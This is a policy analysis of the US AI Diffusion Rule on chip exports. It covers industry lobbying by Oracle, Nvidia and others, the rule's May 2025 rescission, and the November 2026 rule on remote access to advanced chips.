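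On 21 January 2025, Trump's first full day back in office, Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, stood beside him at the White House to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres in which Oracle is a partner. Lake links the donation to Stargate, TikTok and the Ellison family's media deals, but not to the AI Diffusion Rule. Still, Ellison had better access to the president than any lobbyist could offer, and quarterly lobbying reports would not show whether he used it to discuss chip exports.

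### Who else opposed the rule

The companies' allies disagreed about whether the government should fix the rule or replace it, and about what should replace it. Before its release, the trade groups mostly asked for more time. Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in early January asking her to publish any new controls as a proposal, so that companies could comment first. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) wanted Biden to leave the matter to the next administration. SEMI, which represents suppliers of chip-making equipment and materials, also objected.

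SIA and ITI had ties to Nvidia, which lists both among its memberships, along with TechNet, in *Public Policy Engagement* (2025). The document adds that membership does not mean Nvidia agrees with a group's position on any particular issue. According to the Revolving Door Project, ITI spent $2.88 million on federal lobbying across all issues in 2025, and SIA spent $1.82 million. Nvidia does not publish how much of its dues pays for lobbying, which ICCR has criticized.

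Oracle had different allies. Its 2024 membership list includes none of the three groups. Oracle's largest payment, at least $500,000, went to BSA, a software association, and it made smaller payments to business groups for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both Tier 2 countries.

Microsoft wanted to revise the rule but keep much of it. When BIS released the rule, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company could meet its security standards. On 27 February he asked the Trump administration to keep those standards but remove the limits on Tier 2 countries, which he said would push American partners such as Poland, Switzerland and India towards China. This would have suited Microsoft. It was building data centres in several Tier 2 countries and already ran secure cloud services for the US government, so it could have met the standards more easily than a smaller competitor.

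The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives money from technology companies, criticized the rule's basic approach. Its vice president, Daniel Castro, warned that countries forced to choose between the United States and China might choose the one that was not threatening to cut them off.

In April seven Republican senators, including Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, wrote to the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asking him to withdraw the rule. They repeated Glueck's warning about Chinese suppliers. It carried more weight coming from the president's own party, and Lutnick had the authority to act on it.

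On the day the rule was released, European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned that it restricted some EU members but not others, and that the whole bloc should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, also protested. The US government could have satisfied the commissioners and Poland by moving the remaining EU countries into Tier 1, but that would not have helped Oracle in Malaysia.

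### Who wanted to keep it or tighten it

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its position on 30 April, the same day as Huang's appeal. It supported the rule but asked the government to lower the limit on small orders allowed without a licence, because smugglers could exploit it, and to spend more on enforcement. It also wanted Tier 2 countries with secure data centres to be able to get more chips through agreements with Washington.

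Anthropic cited chips hidden in fake pregnancy bumps or packed with live lobsters as evidence of smuggling. Nvidia answered the next day that American firms should focus on innovation instead of telling "tall tales" about how people smuggle large, heavy and sensitive electronics. It also said that America could not "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI".

Customs officers in mainland China and Hong Kong had reported both kinds of smuggling, but with small components, not the large servers that hold the best AI chips. Nvidia was right that these were poor examples, but wrong if it meant that large shipments could not get through. The people behind the $160 million scheme that later led to guilty pleas in Texas used false paperwork and new labels, which work just as well for heavy equipment.

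Both sides of this exchange had a commercial interest. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, who would find it harder to train models with fewer chips. It also runs its models on chips from Amazon and Google, so it depends less on Nvidia than many AI companies do. Anthropic later hired Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council.

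Anthropic was also spending more on lobbying. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that the company's spending rose from $180,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to $1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported $1.56 million, more than Nvidia's $1.29 million. But most of that growth came after the repeal, and Anthropic was fighting the administration over AI regulation as well as chips. It had given the inaugural committee $50,000, a twentieth of Nvidia's donation.

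In Congress, the House select committee on China pressed hardest for controls. Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Trump's national security adviser in January 2025 after DeepSeek's success. They wanted tighter limits on sales to China, and strict licensing for countries such as Singapore unless those governments acted against the resale of chips to Chinese buyers. In April they demanded that Nvidia explain its sales in Asia. Such diversion was their main concern, and their proposal for Singapore would have been harsher than the rule in one respect, because it tied licensing to a country's conduct instead of setting a fixed allocation. Since the senators wanted the rule withdrawn and Moolenaar wanted tougher licensing, Trump could find Republican support for either course.

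Some think-tank analysts were sympathetic to the rule but did not want to keep all of it. In a detailed guide published in January, Lennart Heim of RAND took seriously the idea of using chip exports to build an American-led AI ecosystem, but warned that success depended on how BIS enforced the rule and how partner countries reacted. RAND does much of its work for the US government and has also received millions of dollars for AI research from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) has also received money from Open Philanthropy and from technology and defence companies.

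In June 2025, a month after the rescission, CNAS published the best-known estimate of the chip smuggling that the rule was meant to address. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how little people outside the trade knew about the smuggling. This uncertainty also strengthens the case for tracking chips and paying for more inspectors, which BIS could do without setting quotas for countries such as Poland.

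## From the May 2025 rescission to the November 2026 replacement

On 29 April 2025, two weeks before the compliance date, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering scrapping the rule's three tiers and licensing chip exports worldwide through agreements with individual governments. Officials had also discussed cutting the limit on licence-free small orders from about 1,700 H100s to 500, which would have made the rule stricter for small buyers.

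On 7 May Commerce confirmed that it would drop the rule. The department called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The formal announcement followed on 13 May. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and undermined diplomatic relations, Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports. BIS said it would tell its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, publish a notice rescinding it and issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

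### What the announcement changed in law

Commerce released two versions of the press release. In a PDF dated 12 May, it said it had "initiated" a rescission, and on a web page dated 13 May, it said it had "announced" one. "Initiated" was closer to the truth, because an agency has to publish a new regulation to remove an old one, and Commerce did not do that for another 18 months.

The rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations until November 2026. A company that shipped a large order of H100s to a Polish buyer in June 2025 was still violating it, but BIS had promised not to enforce it. A later administration could have withdrawn that promise and enforced the existing rule. Once the text was removed, it would have had to write a new one.

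Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect and gives Congress a fast procedure for rejecting them. Commerce replied that it had only begun a process and told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO's decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), accepted this for the planned rescission but not for the order to stop enforcing. That order was final, applied to every exporter and suspended their duties under the diffusion rule. In rejecting Commerce's position on the order, GAO also cited the department's own claim that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace".

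The decision came on 12 May 2026, a year after the announcement, and had little practical effect. BIS had not sent the press release to Congress or indicated whether it would, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Even if Congress had voted to reject the policy, Trump could have vetoed the resolution.

### Guidance on China and deals in the Gulf

BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement, none of which created a new licence requirement. Kharon, a company that researches trade and sanctions risks, interpreted the documents as a narrower effort aimed at China's access to chips.

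In the first, BIS warned that anyone using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models, risked breaking US export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. The warning at first covered use "anywhere in the world", but BIS soon dropped those words. The warning suited Nvidia, whose foreign customers now had a legal reason to avoid its main Chinese competitor.

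The other two concerned American chips. One explained when exporters and cloud companies need a licence for customers they know will train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The other listed signs of diversion and the checks that sellers should make. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* describes one of these checks, a closer review of any data centre with more than 10 megawatts of capacity for servers containing such chips. Ten megawatts can power about 7,000 H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling.

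Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement. Nvidia said there that it would supply 18,000 of its newest Blackwell chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, as the first phase of a larger project. Even if those chips scored no higher than the B200, they would have used more than four-fifths of Saudi Arabia's basic allocation under the rule. Two days later, in the United Arab Emirates, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies building there. Oracle joined the campus's first project, Stargate UAE, the following week.

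American companies would have struggled to supply 400,000 chips a year under the 7% limit for a single country, because they would have needed 5.7 million chips worldwide to install just the first year's shipments. The repeal removed the published limits, but the administration kept the power to decide how many chips each country got. Buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed licences, as they had since 2023. Commerce did not authorise G42 and Humain to buy large quantities until November 2025, when it allowed each of them up to 35,000 Blackwell chips.

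### The withdrawn draft and a disputed gap

The promised replacement took a long time. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS said it intended to rescind "portions" of the rule and write a more streamlined framework for deploying American AI abroad. On 26 February 2026 it sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). Reuters reported in early March that officials were considering whether to require foreign investment in American data centres, or security guarantees, for the largest exports.

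BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026) and gave no public explanation. Industry pressure is one possible reason, but there is no direct evidence for it. The draft shows that some officials still wanted broad controls on sales outside China ten months after the repeal.

The AI Diffusion Rule had merged the October 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into its worldwide licence requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, a Chinese-owned buyer in Malaysia could argue that no enforceable requirement covered it.

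On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that such sales needed a licence wherever the subsidiary was. Trump officials disputed that a gap had ever existed, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The article puts the possible gap at 18 months, but BIS had stopped enforcing the rule only a little over a year earlier. Lawyers also saw the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction, according to Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026).

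The officials were probably right about BIS's policy, which had opposed such sales throughout, but the text of the regulations was less clear. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes lasting uncertainty about which parts of the 2025 rule still applied, and says that the November 2026 rule "restores" the earlier country requirements. BIS would not have needed to restore them if they had still been in the regulations. The number of chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in the meantime is unknown.

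### The November 2026 rule

BIS had planned to complete the formal rescission by the end of the 2026 fiscal year, according to the law firm Miller Chevalier (2026), but missed that date by seven weeks. It released an interim final rule on 16 November and published it in the Federal Register three days later. Gayed (2026) gives the citation as 91 FR 74970 in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter.

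BIS's 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, quotas and controls on model weights. Morrison Foerster point out that BIS kept two parts, the exception for manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over foreign-made chips, although Gayed describes the change as a complete repeal.

The rule also adds three sets of controls, the first of which covers rented computing power. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, and an operator must count the chips across all data centres it has linked to work as one. BIS will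 decide applications case by case.

An operator also needs a licence if it takes on such customers after it has received the chips. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show people on shopping sites and social media. The exemption matters to ByteDance, which uses such a system for TikTok and was expected to be one of the largest users of data centres in Malaysia.

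The second set requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, can still receive chips there without a licence if the exporter files reports. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The third set makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that an advanced chip they make for a designer in a restricted country is not a controlled AI chip.

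Most of the rule took effect on publication, 19 November 2026. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report, says that it took effect on release, but the rule's text gives the publication date. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Some shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

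BIS said in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's new term for AI, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had never happened before in the fellow's experience.

News organisations linked the rule to Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. Tang reports that he resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. BIS did not mention Huang in its press release. The scandal may have affected the rule's timing, but it does not explain why the rule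 exists, because the idea was older. Tom's Hardware had reported in *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* that officials might show companies a similar rule as early as September, and the House had already passed a bill to control remote access.

### What Oracle got

The new rule is closer to Oracle's position than the old one was, except on procedure.

| | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Interim final rule, 2026 | Oracle's position |
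|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Licence requirement worldwide, with three tiers | Earlier country list restored, five countries added | Opposed the tiers, supported the ban on China |
| Quantities | Country quotas and percentage limits | No quotas | Opposed both |
| Rented computing | No training of the most advanced closed models for customers outside the US and Tier 1 | Licence to serve Chinese-owned customers above 12 million TPP | Regulate only very large installations and their customers |
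| US cloud companies | Approval with security conditions; at least half of chips at home | No licence in the five countries if the exporter files reports | Called the conditions unworkable |
| Public comment | After issue, ending on the day compliance began | After issue, with most duties already in force | Comment on a proposal first |

Oracle can now fill a 100,000-chip site in Malaysia regardless of what it owns elsewhere. It still needs a licence to rent more than a small part of the site to Chinese companies for anything except recommender systems. The threshold of 760 H100s is far below the size of the installations that Glueck had proposed to regulate.

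Nvidia did less well, because its non-American customers in the five countries now need licences. Gayed reports that BIS has deleted the exception for small orders that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given some of them, so a Malaysian university would now apparently need a licence for its first H100.

Oracle's complaint about consultation fits the 2026 rule better than the 2025 one. In 2025 companies had four months to comment and prepare before they had to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). In 2026 the first new licence requirements took effect three days after the rule's release, and comments are due on 19 January 2027, two months after most of the rule took effect.

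### Did the campaign cause the repeal?

The companies had pressed the administration for months when it announced the rescission, two days before the rule's compliance deadline. The timing is consistent with their campaign having influenced the decision, but is weak evidence of that, because the deadline would have forced a decision regardless of who was lobbying.

Commerce also complained about innovation and bureaucracy, much like Finkle's statement in January. But Republicans already talked about Biden's regulations in this way, and Finkle was clearly writing for an incoming administration that he expected to agree with him. An argument specific to the campaign, such as Glueck's calculation that an approved company could serve only three and a half countries, would be stronger evidence of the industry's influence, but the reasons BIS gave in May were much more general.

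Trump might well have repealed the rule without any campaign. He revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, and the AI Diffusion Rule was an obvious next target. But a general dislike of regulation can't explain all of his administration's chip policy. In April 2025, while deciding what to do about the rule, the administration imposed a new restriction on Nvidia.

The restriction concerned the H20. On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the chip to China, citing the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge for stock and commitments it could no longer use, a larger and more immediate loss than anything the AI Diffusion Rule had yet cost the company. Any influence Nvidia had that spring, including through Huang's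 access to the president, was not enough to prevent the restriction when officials thought that a sale would directly help China.

Nvidia later regained much of what it had lost. In July the administration said it would grant H20 licences, and in January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for some chips sold to China with case-by-case review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said in the bureau's announcement that selling the more powerful H200 in China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is very close to Nvidia's argument. But these decisions came after the repeal, so they are poor evidence of how much influence the company had in May 2025.

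Allied governments' complaints probably mattered less than BIS implied when it cited diplomatic relations as a reason for the rescission. The European Commission and Poland had both protested, but a change to the tiers would have satisfied them, and the administration had announced tariffs on the same countries in April without much concern for their objections.

Officials' wish to bargain country by country is a better explanation. It fits the Reuters report of 29 April, the Gulf deals and the draft of February 2026, none of which suggests that officials wanted to leave chip exports to the market. The AI Diffusion Rule also allowed agreements with governments, but it set fixed limits that a president could not easily exceed to close a deal. The campaign could still have played a part, because Nvidia and Oracle both stood to gain from the Gulf projects and may have encouraged them.

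The campaign's influence is most plausible in the two weeks after 29 April. On that date, officials were still considering a revised rule with a lower limit on small orders, a change Anthropic publicly requested the next day. By 13 May, they had decided to stop enforcing the whole rule without a replacement ready. In between, Huang made his appeal in Washington and the administration prepared for Trump's visit to the Gulf. Either could have swayed officials, and the public record does not show which did.
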